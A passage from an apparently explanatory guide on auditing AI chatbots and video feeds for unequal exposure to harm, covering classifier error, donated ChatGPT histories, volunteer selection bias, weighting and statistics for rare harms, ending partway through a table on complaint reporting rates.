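The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Morosini and colleagues applied to their 18 tests on X, limits the expected proportion of false findings among those an auditor reports. The auditor ranks the tests by p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The smallest p-value is compared with 0.05 ÷ 18, or 0.0028, the second smallest with twice that, and so on up to 0.05. Every result up to the last one that passes counts as a finding. The two results on X that were no longer significant after the correction had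 p-values of 0.024, for location and polarising posts, and 0.031, for age and toxic posts, against thresholds of 0.0028 and 0.0056.

Corrections make real differences harder to detect. If the comparison of loan scams had to meet the 0.0028 threshold, the auditor would need about 480 accounts per group instead of 260. The auditor needs fewer accounts if they name one main comparison before collecting any data and treat the others as leads, which a second audit can test with new accounts.

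### When the classifier mislabels harm

Audits collect far more videos than people can watch, so auditors increasingly use AI models to label them. Saffari and Pierri compared four models with the judgements of native speakers and chose the most accurate, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a test on 290 videos, it missed 48 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 24 of the 190 harmless ones as harmful. Its agreement with people was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The task is hard for people too, since the two native speakers in each country initially disagreed on about a fifth of the videos.

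Gemini flagged 60 percent of the harmful videos in the Italian sample but only 33 percent in the French one, which makes TikTok look safer in France. To correct for this, Saffari and Pierri multiplied each measured rate by the proportion of flagged videos that were truly harmful and divided it by the proportion of harmful videos that Gemini flagged. This raised the French rates by about half, the Italian by a third and the Swedish by a fifth. By their calculation, the correction put France above Italy for the 40-year-old accounts. Each correction is uncertain because it rests on fewer than 100 videos.

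Rare harms are harder to measure, because even a good classifier's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. If a classifier finds 90 percent of loan scams and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless videos, its false alarms will outnumber the scams whenever scams make up less than about 1 percent of videos.

| | Group A | Group B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harmful share | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.50 |
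| Share the classifier flags | 1.09% | 1.18% | 0.92 |
| Share left after people check every flagged video | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.50 |
| The same, if the classifier finds only 60% of scams in group A's language | 0.06% | 0.18% | 0.33 |

The false alarms almost erase the difference between the groups. The auditor could subtract them, but would have to know their rate very precisely. If the auditor believed it was 0.95 percent when it was 1 percent, group A's estimated share would be 0.16 percent instead of 0.10. Checking the flagged videos by hand is more reliable, and it is feasible because the classifier flags only about 220 of group A's 20,000 videos.

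Checking only flagged videos does not reveal the scams that the classifier missed. Searching the rest is impractical, because only about one in 10,000 of group A's unflagged videos is a scam. The auditor can instead collect known scams in each group's language from other sources, run the classifier on them and count how many it flags.

Gemini's safety filter refused to judge about 1 percent of the videos that Saffari and Pierri submitted, most often because of nudity. Other failures brought the share of videos without a verdict to 1.8 percent. Counting all of these as harmful or all as harmless moved the national rates, which were between 27 and 36 percent, by only a point or two. But if a harm appeared in 0.10 percent of the labelled videos, the same missing share would mean its rate among all videos could be anywhere from 0.10 to 1.9 percent.

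## Collecting exposure records from volunteers

An auditor needs to know what real people watch and ask in order to weight sock puppets' results by real behaviour. Volunteers can supply this by sharing their own records. The records are also evidence of exposure, since they list outputs that reached someone. The auditor can ask the volunteers their age, gender and ethnicity instead of guessing.

### Why surveys are not enough

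Asking people how much they use a service is cheaper, but their answers are unreliable. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 106 estimates of how closely self-reported digital media use matches logged use. The correlation was only moderate, and the reports were rarely accurate. Questionnaires about problematic use matched the logs even less.

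Errors in self-reported use distort the comparison most when one group misjudges its use more than another. On the video app, the disparity would disappear if group A had overstated its screen time by half and group B had reported accurately. Researchers can check for this with logs donated by members of both groups, but not with a survey alone.

Surveys may be better at measuring how much people use a system than what they do with it. Voncken (2025), in *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, compared survey answers from 24 people with 24 donated ChatGPT histories. Daily activity was similar in both, but the share of people who said they typically wrote paragraph-length prompts was 54 percentage points higher than the logs suggested. The median number of task types was two in the survey and four in the logs. The samples were tiny, and Voncken did not link answers to logs, so the study cannot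 show how accurate any individual was.

Surveys also miss exposures that people did not notice, such as a fraudulent loan offer that someone took for a genuine one.

### Four routes to the records

| Route | What it records | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data export: a file the user requests from the company | Activity from months or years before the study began | Outputs the company leaves out, such as videos the user scrolled past, and usually anything the user deleted |
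| Browser extension: a program in the donor's browser | Pages as they appeared, including recommendations the donor ignored | Phone apps, other browsers and private windows |
| Screen capture: an app that photographs the phone's screen at intervals | Whatever is on the screen, in most apps | Sound, and anything that appears between two pictures |
| Research panel: people whom an organisation pays to run such tools for months | The same people over time, with their demographics on file | Whatever its tools miss, and members who leave |

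Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people in the EU have the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. They can give this file, which researchers call a data download package, to an auditor. For chatbots, the file is close to ideal because the answer itself is the exposure. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes the contents of ChatGPT's export: the user's prompts and the answers, the time and model for each, the user's ratings of answers, and uploaded files. The export does not cover other companies' chatbots or the assistants inside messaging apps and search engines.

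Feed exports are weaker records of exposure. A watch history typically lists the videos a user played, but not those the app displayed and the user ignored. It also contains links instead of the videos themselves, and some links may no longer work.

The legal right may also become narrower. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU digital law, would let companies refuse or charge for access requests they consider abusive. According to *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), a paper by the digital rights network EDRi, companies could also object that a request does not exclusively serve data protection purposes. Requests made to help researchers would clearly be open to this objection. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the EU's data protection authorities welcome a clearer definition of abuse but want it to depend on abusive intent.

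Browser extensions can record what a user saw as well as what they played. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), a study of extremist videos on YouTube, used an extension that logged the pages people visited and the links on them, took snapshots of selected pages, and collected a year of activity from before installation. But extensions do not work inside phone apps. *Beyond APIs*, a tutorial from the National Internet Observatory research project at Northeastern University, notes that records of what people see on phones are especially rare, although much online activity happens there.

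Screen capture covers phones, but it can miss outputs that appear only briefly. An app that takes a screenshot every five seconds has a 40 percent chance of catching a video that the user skips after two seconds. The app also captures bank balances and private messages, so software on the phone has to discard those.

These gaps can change the result of a group comparison. Suppose members of group A play 50 percent of the videos the app shows them, and members of group B play 80 percent. Group A does 10 percent of its viewing on computers, and group B does 40 percent. For simplicity, assume scams are equally common on phones and computers, and among played and skipped videos.

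| Source of the count | Scams per person per month, A | Scams per person per month, B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the app showed | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Export that lists only played videos | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Extension that covers only computers | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

Both incomplete sources still give the correct harmful share, but they make group A look better off per person. The auditor can correct the counts by dividing them by the fraction of videos each source captures. For example, the auditor can use donors' phone settings to find out how much of their viewing happens on phones. If people skip scams faster than other videos, the export will understate the harmful share as well as the counts.

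### The procedure

On the video app, an auditor who relies on exports would work through six steps.

1. Recruit. Many studies use websites that pay people for small online tasks, such as Prolific and Clickworker. People who agree to donate may differ from those who refuse, which the auditor has to correct for later. Entry rules can make this worse. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of activity. That suited a study of change over time, but an exposure audit also needs light users.
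2. Survey the donors. The auditor asks for the traits that define the groups, and which other devices and accounts the donor uses. For ethnicity and health, this requires explicit consent or another of the GDPR's exceptions.
3. Guide the export. Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Wrapped*, found that exporting chat histories ranges from cumbersome to impossible, depending on the company. Donors need step-by-step instructions and a reminder to come back when the file is ready.
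4. Filter on the donor's own device. A program keeps only the fields the study needs and removes names and contact details before anything reaches the researchers.
5. Obtain consent for what remains. Donors who agreed to take part at the start may not have known what their file contained, so they should inspect it before they upload it. The extension that collected Character.AI conversations for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) let people review and redact their chats this way.
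6. Classify the harm, with the donor's group hidden from reviewers as in a sock-puppet audit.

Allowing donors to remove records protects them but can bias the result, because people are likely to remove what embarrasses them. A teenager might delete a conversation about self-harm, which is the kind of exposure an auditor wants to count. The program should at least report how many records each donor removed. An auditor can also run the classifier on the donor's device and collect only the counts. That reveals much less about the donor, but nobody can recheck the labels or apply a different definition of harm.

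### What volunteers' feeds have shown

A browser extension can let researchers compare a person's feed with the one they would have received without ranking. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), a team led by Smitha Milli recruited American adults who used Twitter. Participants installed a Chrome extension that spent a few minutes copying tweets from their timelines before removing itself. The researchers then asked them how they felt about those tweets.

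*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which reuses the data, explains that the extension collected each user's ranked and chronological feeds at the same time. The ranked feed contained more emotional posts and more posts that disparaged people on the other side, though users did not necessarily prefer them. Because both feeds belonged to the same person, differences between people cannot explain the gap. But the study recorded only one short moment on a laptop or desktop computer, so it cannot show how many hostile posts anyone saw in a month. *Rabble-Rousers* also describes an experiment by Twitter's researchers, who could assign about two million users to a chronological feed, which outsiders cannot do.

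Researchers have used advertising panels to compare groups directly. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) followed 132 people for three months and collected more than 32,000 of the ads they received. It surveyed the participants about their own ads and used the answers to define four categories of problematic ads, including scams and clickbait. Older people and members of minority groups were especially likely to receive problematic ads.

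Advertisers had set no specific targeting for 22 percent of the problematic ads, so the researchers infer that Facebook's delivery system played a significant part in the uneven distribution. That is reasonable for those ads, but advertisers' choices could account for much of the disparity in the other 78 percent. The panel was also so small that a minority making up a tenth of it would have had 13 members, and one person with an unusual feed could noticeably change the group's average.

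Larger panels exist but still contain few people from small groups. The National Internet Observatory has collected browsing data from about 10,000 Americans since November 2022 and has 2,000 to 3,000 active participants, according to its page *For Researchers*. A group that makes up 2 percent of the panel would have 40 to 60 active members. The Observatory offers Android and iOS apps and a browser extension, and pays people who keep one running for at least 30 days. It plans to release data on the use of generative AI. According to its *Browser Extension Guide*, the extension collects nothing in private browsing windows, where people may be more likely to view things they find embarrassing.

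### Donated ChatGPT histories

The largest donation of complete chatbot histories with known demographics comes from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Between December 2025 and February 2026, researchers recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users through Clickworker, who uploaded 202,590 conversations dating back to December 2022 and reported their age and gender. Several papers use this panel, so their results are not independent of one another.

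Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found 15,555 conversations about health. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, and counted a conversation as high-risk if its worst answer scored 3 or less. Their paper gives a rate per conversation, and multiplying that by the number of conversations per donor gives a rough rate per donor.

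| Country | Donors | Health conversations | High-risk share of those conversations | High-risk conversations per donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 557 | 6,343 | 21.5% | 2.4 |
| Nigeria | 243 | 2,976 | 20.6% | 2.5 |
| Brazil | 246 | 4,657 | 22.3% | 4.2 |
| Pakistan | 206 | 1,579 | 26.3% | 2.0 |

Pakistani donors had the highest rate per conversation but the lowest number per person, because they had fewer conversations about health. Brazilian donors each had about twice as many high-risk conversations as Pakistani donors. The last column covers each donor's whole history, and these vary in length, so a proper comparison would divide by months of use.

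The high-risk share was about the same for women and men in India, Brazil and Pakistan. In Nigeria it was 27.7 percent for women and 10.0 percent for men. Only 159 Nigerian donors had any health conversations, so a few people with many risky ones could account for part of the difference. Measuring by conversation may also matter, because a long conversation is more likely than a short one to contain at least one bad answer. A group with longer conversations will therefore have a higher rate even if each answer is equally safe.

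One author read 128 of the conversations that Gemini had rated high-risk and found a specific failure in every one, such as unsafe dosage advice or no suggestion to see a doctor. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that any risky answers Gemini missed would only make their estimates too low. This is true of the overall rate, but missed answers could distort comparisons between groups if Gemini misses more of them in some languages, as an earlier version did in the TikTok audit of France, Italy and Sweden.

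Full histories also make it possible to judge whether a response could harm the particular user who received it. For 5,657 conversations, the researchers gave Gemini a profile compiled from what the user had revealed in earlier chats, such as an illness or a medicine. About a quarter of the conversations that Gemini had rated low-risk were then rated high-risk. The change was largest for fitness advice, since a workout that suits most people can injure someone who has just had surgery.

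Under the new ratings, conversations by users aged 36 and over were also 1.46 times as likely to move into the high-risk category as those by users aged 18 to 25, after adjustment for the topic and the original score. Part of this difference may come from the instructions, which allowed Gemini to subtract a point for very vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute the differences between groups to what each had disclosed, not to worse treatment by ChatGPT.

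Comparisons over several years must also account for changes in the system. The high-risk share rose with each major model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. If members of one group started using ChatGPT later, they would appear worse off partly because newer models wrote a larger share of their answers. An auditor should therefore compare groups over the same months.

A 2026 study by Karnam and colleagues, presented at the web conference WWW, shows how recruitment and analysis limit what donated histories can establish. They paid 300 Prolific users in the United States and four European countries $5 each for their ChatGPT conversations, which contained about 825,000 exchanges. They tracked how use changed over time but did not rate the answers for harm. The OpenAI model that labelled the data returned no usable result for 246 conversations, less than 0.2 percent of the total,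 some of which were too long for it to read. An exposure audit should not drop long conversations, though, because in cases like Adam Raine's the harm can develop over many messages.

For a study presented at a workshop of CHI, a human–computer interaction conference, Fang and colleagues recruited 82 American adults through social media. The participants donated 48,495 ChatGPT and Claude conversations in return for a personal report. The researchers associated 92 percent of the 24 women with over-reliance on AI, compared with 73 percent of all participants.

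The researchers analysed only what people wrote, not the chatbots' answers, so these figures do not measure harmful exposures. The analysis also assigned three "red flags" to every participant, even if their conversations were entirely harmless. Fang and colleagues describe the group differences as exploratory.

### Public collections without known users

Researchers can use much larger collections of chatbot conversations, but these do not identify the groups that users belong to. WildChat gives people free access to ChatGPT through its own website if they agree to share their conversations. A version with 4.7 million conversations has about 2.6 million users, but Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95 percent of them had only one conversation, which is too few to estimate a person's usage. Users also know that others will read what they write, which may affect what they ask. Mollaeefar,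 Van Landuyt and colleagues, in *Chatbot Confessions*, add that anonymous, unrestricted access attracted a particular kind of user and a disproportionate amount of toxic conversation.

Other collections gather conversations that people have published through a chatbot's "share" button. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used web archives to find 142,808 of them. *sharetrawl*, which extends that dataset every week, had 244,484 by September 2026, from ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and six other services. Its developers also search code repositories, forums and social media for links. Of the conversations that AI models scored, 6.15 percent were flagged as harmful. The rate was 10.4 percent for Grok and 4.1 percent for ChatGPT, but the scores were based on users' messages as well as the chatbots' answers, so these rates do not measure harmful outputs alone.

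How researchers collect conversations affects the result. Yan and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 5.2 percent of chatbot messages in WildChat, 4.1 percent in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 3.2 percent in their own dataset. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people try out different models. None of these figures is the rate for chatbot users in general.

Shared conversations also cannot support a comparison between groups, even if an auditor could guess who wrote them. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers in 1 percent of conversations with each of two groups, and each group has a million conversations. Members of group B share one in 1,000 of both their harmful and harmless conversations. Members of group A share harmless conversations at the same rate but share one in 100 harmful ones to warn others. Group A will then have shared 100 harmful conversations and 990 harmless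 ones, so 9.2 percent of its shared conversations are harmful. Group B will have shared 10 harmful and 990 harmless, or 1 percent. Group A's rate appears about nine times as high as group B's, although the chatbot treats the groups identically.

The auditor cannot correct for differences in what groups share without knowing how often each group shares each kind of conversation, and the collection contains only shared conversations. It also lacks the number of users and how much they use the chatbot, so the auditor cannot calculate a rate per person. Auditors can still use such collections to find kinds of harm they had not thought of and to test a classifier on real conversations.

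### Protecting donors and the people they mention

Removing names does not make a chat history anonymous. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied 1,057 members of the four-country panel. They removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, religion or ethnicity, then asked a language model to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. It identified the country of 95 percent of the Indian users and 81 percent of the Brazilians. For half of the users, the answer was correct after the first 5 percent of their messages and did not change as the model read more.

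The model's errors followed stereotypes. It tended to label people who asked technical questions as men and people who wrote fluent English as Americans. It identified gender correctly for 89 percent of men but only 50 percent of women, and it placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. Although a donor may be easy to profile, these inferences would be poor labels for an audit.

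Secure storage and limited access matter as much as redaction. Karnam and colleagues never collected the file with users' profile details, and they plan to delete the conversations within three years of finishing the project. Northeastern University allows approved researchers to analyse the Observatory's data only in a "clean room", a secure online workspace from which they cannot remove the data. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella published safety ratings and demographics for each conversation, so others can recalculate the group rates without reading anyone's chats.

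Donors can consent only for themselves, but their records also describe other people. Karnam and colleagues found information about family or friends in 12.8 percent of exchanges. The filter on the donor's device should therefore remove other people's details as well as the donor's.

An AI system's answer can also put someone other than the user at risk. In Nigeria, 11 percent of women's health conversations concerned a dependant, such as a child, compared with 1 percent of men's. In one high-risk conversation in the panel, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease. An audit that groups exposures by the user's age would record the infant's risk as a risk to an adult, so the auditor should also record whom each question was about.

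## Correcting for who volunteers and for rare harms

Donated records describe only the people who agreed to share them, so they are open to selection bias. Rare harms are also hard to estimate from these records, because even a large set of donors may include few or no people who experienced them.

### How many people donate

Most people decline or drop out when researchers ask for their data. To find out how much gambling content Americans see on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, *Online Sports Betting Hits Social Feeds* (Barari, Kresovich and Emery, 2026) asked members of a panel for their data. The research institute NORC recruits this panel from randomly chosen households. *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?* (Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues, 2024) asked German Facebook users for two small files. *Can We Get Rid of Bias?* (Hase and Haim, 2024) asked German students and a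 larger online panel for data from up to four platforms. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) invited people who had already taken a survey about TikTok to share data.

| Study | People invited | Agreed | Donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barari and colleagues | 2,557 | 32% | 14% |
| Keusch and colleagues | 1,092 | 66% | 32% |
| Hase and Haim, students | 345 | 63% | 20% |
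| Hase and Haim, online panel | 2,039 | 52% | 12% |
| *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* | 1,590 | 27% | At most 14% |

The German Facebook users probably donated more often because everyone in their panel had already let researchers install tracking software on a device. The American figure leaves out people who never answered the survey. Of the panel members NORC sampled, 23 percent completed it in 2024 and 30 percent in the later rounds, so the 363 donors were about 3 percent of everyone sampled.

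Many people who agree to donate their data never manage to send any. Keusch and colleagues asked those who had failed why, and 83 percent of the 41 who answered described a technical problem. Help does not necessarily solve this. Hase and Haim tested personal support with the export, a personalised report on the donor's media use, and a video about the value of donations to society. None raised the donation rate. Among the students, 24 percent donated without support, compared with 19 percent of those who had help requesting their data and 16 percent of those who had help uploading it. The support was compulsory, which may have made donating seem like more work.

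Studies that ask for donations repeatedly lose more people. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* (Wedel and Ohme, 2026) reports that 12.8 percent of 2,318 German users donated data, and that 68 percent of those donors gave nothing when asked again six months later. About one donor in seven deleted something before sending the first file. They mostly removed text they had written and account names, but nobody deleted any TikTok viewing history, which consists of times and links. Deletion may therefore be a smaller problem for audits of feeds than for audits of chatbots, where the record is all text.

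### How donors differ from other people

A low donation rate biases an estimate only if donors differ from people who don't donate. Hase and Haim compared donors with everyone who had taken their surveys and found no consistent differences in age, gender, education or income. But the share of people with strong technical skills was 11 percentage points higher among student donors and 14 points higher among donors in the online panel. Donors were also further to the left politically, and those in the online panel used social media more.

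Other comparisons found little difference in usage. Keusch and colleagues found that donors used Facebook about as often as non-donors. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), researchers requested a second set of records from 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories. The 425 who sent them had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, compared with 0.259 for the others. Because all 767 had donated once, this comparison cannot show how they differ from people who never donate.

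An auditor also needs to know whether donors differ from non-donors in the harm they receive, which few studies can measure. Keusch (2025) found that older adults who donated smartphone activity data reported better health and more physical activity than the full survey sample, so the bias affected what the data were meant to measure.

The YouTube study *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* gives the clearest warning about relying on volunteers. It offered a browser extension to three groups and counted how many people installed it. In the nationally representative group, 778 of 2,000 people (39 percent) did, compared with 31 percent of heavy YouTube users. Among 1,000 people who had expressed strong racial or gender resentment, only 10 percent did, although people with such views watched extremist and similar channels far more. The extension worked only in Chrome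 and Firefox, so browser choice may explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

Something similar could happen with chatbots. Fang and colleagues removed personal details from donated conversations and kept only the analysis, yet participants still worried that someone would judge them. People whose chats contain the harm an auditor is looking for may have the most to worry about. Auditors also cannot assume that a correction from another platform will work. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, point to evidence that donation rates and the traits that predict donation vary between platforms.

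### What weighting can repair

Survey researchers usually correct an unbalanced sample by weighting. A person's weight is their category's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If women are half of group A but only a quarter of its donors, each woman gets a weight of 2 and each man gets a weight of two-thirds.

Suppose that loan scams on the video app reach only 5 percent of group A, and that each of those people sees 12 a month. The group's average is still 0.6. The scams reach 8 percent of the younger half of the group and 2 percent of the older half. Group B's donors are typical of group B, so the auditor correctly estimates its average as 0.4. The estimate for group A depends on who holds back:

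| Who is half as likely to donate | Group A's average, unweighted | Group A's average, weighted by age |
|---|---|---|
| Younger members | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Members who see scams | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Younger members, and within each age group those who see scams | 0.24 | 0.31 |

Weighting by age gives the right answer when only age affects donation. When seeing scams makes people less likely to donate, those who see them make up 2.6 percent of the donors instead of 5 percent. Weighting restores the balance between young and old, but each age group still contains too few people who see scams. The audit would then report that members of group A see fewer scams than members of group B, when they actually see 1.5 times as many. Adding gender, region or education to the weights would not help unless those traits also identified who sees scams.

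*Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025) attributes selection bias to the link between taking part and the measured quantity. Weights remove the bias only if they account for that link, which is hard to do. In the gambling study, for example, NORC weighted its survey by age, gender, region, ethnicity and education, none of which shows whether someone follows betting accounts.

A better survey can improve the weights. *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) recommends giving everyone a questionnaire, including people who then refuse to donate. The auditor of the video app could ask everyone whether they had recently looked for a loan. If 10 percent of the people invited from group A had looked for one, but only 5 percent of the group's donors had, each of those donors would count double. This corrects for the part of the selection that the question captures, but people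 may see scams without having looked for a loan.

Statisticians have also developed methods for cases where participation depends on the outcome. *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) combines the volunteers with a separate random sample and a model of how the outcome affects participation. The researcher has to assume the mathematical form of that model, and the accuracy of the result depends on that assumption.

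### How strong the selection would have to be

Since the auditor cannot observe how strongly exposure affects donation, the best remedy is a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation for a range of possible values. The relative donation rate is the donation rate of people who see scams divided by that of people who don't. For each value, the auditor can work back from the donors to the whole group:

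*(share who see scams ÷ share who don't, in the group) = (the same ratio among donors) ÷ relative donation rate*

Among group A's donors, the ratio of people who see scams to people who don't is 2.6 to 97.4, or 0.0267. If people who see scams are half as likely to donate as people who don't, the ratio in the whole group is twice as high, 0.0534, which means that about 5 percent of members see scams.

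| Relative donation rate in group A | Group A's average | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 0.76 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.14 | 2.86 |

The finding that group A is better off reverses if members who see scams are less than about three-quarters as likely to donate as other members. The resentful group in the YouTube study installed the extension at a quarter of the national sample's rate, so selection this strong is plausible, and the auditor should not report the finding. It would be much safer if reversing it required a relative rate of 0.05.

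This calculation assumes no selection in group B. If people who see scams are half as likely to donate in both groups, and scams reach a similarly small part of each, the correction roughly doubles both averages and hardly changes their ratio. The correction affects the ratio more when selection is stronger in one group, for instance because its members trust researchers less. Keusch and colleagues found that people who trusted researchers more were more willing to donate and more likely to succeed in donating, so the auditor should measure trust in each group.

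*Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) offers a more general method, with free software, for estimating how much bias could come from traits that the weights leave out. It warns that the results cannot replace knowledge of the subject, so in an audit someone has to judge whether a relative rate of 0.76 is likely.

### When a few people receive most of the harm

Some real distributions are more concentrated than the example in which 5 percent of a group see all the scams. In the YouTube study, 6.1 percent of the 1,181 participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6 percent of participants, equivalent to about seven people, accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on such videos. Among those who watched any, the mean was 8.1 minutes a week but the median was 0.6 minutes.

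Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed similar findings in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. On Twitter, 1 percent of users accounted for 80 percent of exposures to links from dubious websites around the 2016 US election. Less than 1 percent of Americans consumed 85 percent of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. Budak and colleagues argue that public debate overstates typical exposure, partly because people quote large counts without a denominator. For example, the 20 most-viewed Facebook posts in the United States in early 2023 had 776 million views, only 0.04 percent of all views there. They conclude that platforms should be held accountable for what happens to the small minority with the heaviest exposure, whose risk of harm is greatest.

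Most of these studies classify whole websites or channels and miss what people see in phone apps. The evidence also comes mainly from the United States and Western Europe. The size of the minority depends on the harm. Barari and colleagues found that 10 percent of their participants saw about half of the gambling content, and that over a third saw some in a single week.

Concentration makes averages much less precise. The table shows three ways in which group A could average 0.6 scams per person:

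| Who sees the scams | 95% confidence interval with 1,000 donors | Donors needed for a margin of ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | 0.55 to 0.65 | 230 |
| 5% of members, 12 each | 0.44 to 0.76 | 2,600 |
| 0.5% of members, 120 each | 0.08 to 1.12 | 27,500 |

Even these intervals can be misleading in small samples. In the last case, more than a third of random samples of 200 donors would include nobody who saw a scam. In those samples, the average would be zero and the usual formula would give an interval of zero width, so the auditor would seem certain that there was no harm. Resampling the donors by computer wouldn't help, because it can only reuse people already in the sample.

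Analysts often drop or cap extreme values to make an average more stable. In an exposure audit, this would discard the people who received most of the harm. It is better to report the share of each group that saw any scams, the average number those people saw, and the share of all scams that went to the most exposed 1 percent. The auditor should also say how many donors each figure is based on.

### When there are few cases or none

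Suppose the auditor also looks for a rarer harm, videos that trick people into revealing their bank passwords, and finds that none of 1,000 donors from group A received one last month. The true share of the group that received one could still be above zero. If it were 0.3 percent, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no cases about 5 percent of the time, and less often if the share were higher. The upper 95 percent limit is therefore about 0.3 percent, which is 6,000 people in a group of 2 million.

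The general shortcut, which statisticians call the rule of three, is:

*Upper 95% limit when there are no cases = 3 ÷ number of people*

A panel with 50 members from a small minority therefore can't rule out a rate of about 6 percent. The rule of three assumes a random sample and a perfect classifier. If people who receive these videos are half as likely to donate, the upper limit for 1,000 donors doubles to 0.6 percent. If the classifier also finds only 60 percent of the videos, and each affected person receives just one, the limit rises to 1 percent.

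Comparing two groups takes far more people. The standard formula for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the 5 percent significance level is:

*People per group = 7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that received the harm. If they are 0.30 percent in group A and 0.15 percent in group B, the auditor needs about 15,600 donors from each group, who would include about 47 cases in group A and 23 in group B. At the rate Wedel and Ohme achieved, the auditor would have to invite about 122,000 people per group. If the shares were 3 and 1.5 percent, the auditor would need only about 1,500 donors per group. Each person counts once, so the auditor doesn't need the clustering correction used with sock puppets' videos.

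### Finding more cases

An auditor can get more cases from the same number of donors by **oversampling** a high-risk category and weighting the results back to the true proportions. Hosseinmardi and colleagues oversampled far-right viewers. Suppose 10 percent of group A have searched for loans, and 2.1 percent of those people received a password scam, compared with 0.1 percent of the others. The group's overall share is 0.30 percent, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about three cases. If half of the 1,000 donors had searched for loans, the sample would contain about 11.

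Precision improves less than the number of cases suggests. The 1,000 oversampled donors give only about as precise an estimate as 1,470 randomly chosen ones, because the estimate still depends on the rate among people who haven't searched for loans, and the sample now contains fewer of them. Oversampling helps most when nearly all the cases fall in a category that the auditor can identify in advance.

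Oversampling a category also requires people in it to take part. The YouTube researchers recruited 1,000 resentful people because they expected them to see more harmful videos, but obtained records from 97. Oversampling does not remove selection within the category, since the most exposed loan searchers may still refuse.

The auditor can also pool records over a longer period. If different people receive password scams each month, about 1.8 percent of group A and 0.9 percent of group B would receive at least one in six months. The auditor would then need about 2,600 donors per group instead of 15,600. Pooling helps less when a harm falls repeatedly on the same people. If the same people receive the scams every month, the shares stay at 0.30 and 0.15 percent, and the auditor still needs about 15,600 donors per group for this comparison.

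Requesting data for longer periods also increases dropout. *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) found this effect for Facebook and Instagram data and attributed it largely to the platforms taking longer to deliver the files. Wedel and Ohme report that TikTok's export typically covered three months of viewing and Instagram's only seven days, so six months of records would require repeated donations. Pooling data over a long period can also hide a change in the system, such as a new filter that stopped the scams halfway through.

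### Reporting an upper limit

When there are very few or no cases, the auditor should report an upper limit for each group and no disparity ratio. If neither group has a case among its 1,000 donors, the true ratio could take any value. If group A has none and group B has three, group A's share could be as high as 0.3 percent, while group B's 95 percent interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.9 percent, so either group could be worse off.

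An upper limit can still settle a question if someone has decided beforehand what rate would be unacceptable. If a regulator would act when more than 1 percent of a group receive password scams in a month, a limit of 0.3 percent is enough to show that the rate is lower, provided that selection and missed cases could not make the true rate more than three times the limit. If the regulator would act at 0.01 percent, an audit can show that the rate is lower only if it has at least 30,000 donors and finds no cases among them.

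## Using complaints and incident reports without a denominator

Rare harms are hard to find in small panels of donors, but some people who experience them complain to the company, a regulator or a consumer group. Any user can complain, so even a harm that reaches one person in 10,000 may produce some complaints among ten million users. But an auditor who counts complaints doesn't know how many other people had the same experience and didn't complain, or whether one group stays silent more often than another.

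### What a complaint records

A complaint exists only if someone received a harmful output, noticed the harm and decided to report it:

*Reports = harmful exposures × share that people notice × share of those that they report*

The last two factors multiplied together are the reporting rate. Suppose the video app has these figures for one month:

| | Group A | Group B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
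| Harmful exposures | 1.2 million | 3.2 million | 0.375 |
| Share that people notice | 2% | 5% | 0.4 |
| Share of those that they report | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Reporting rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2 |
| Reports | 1,200 | 16,000 | 0.075 |
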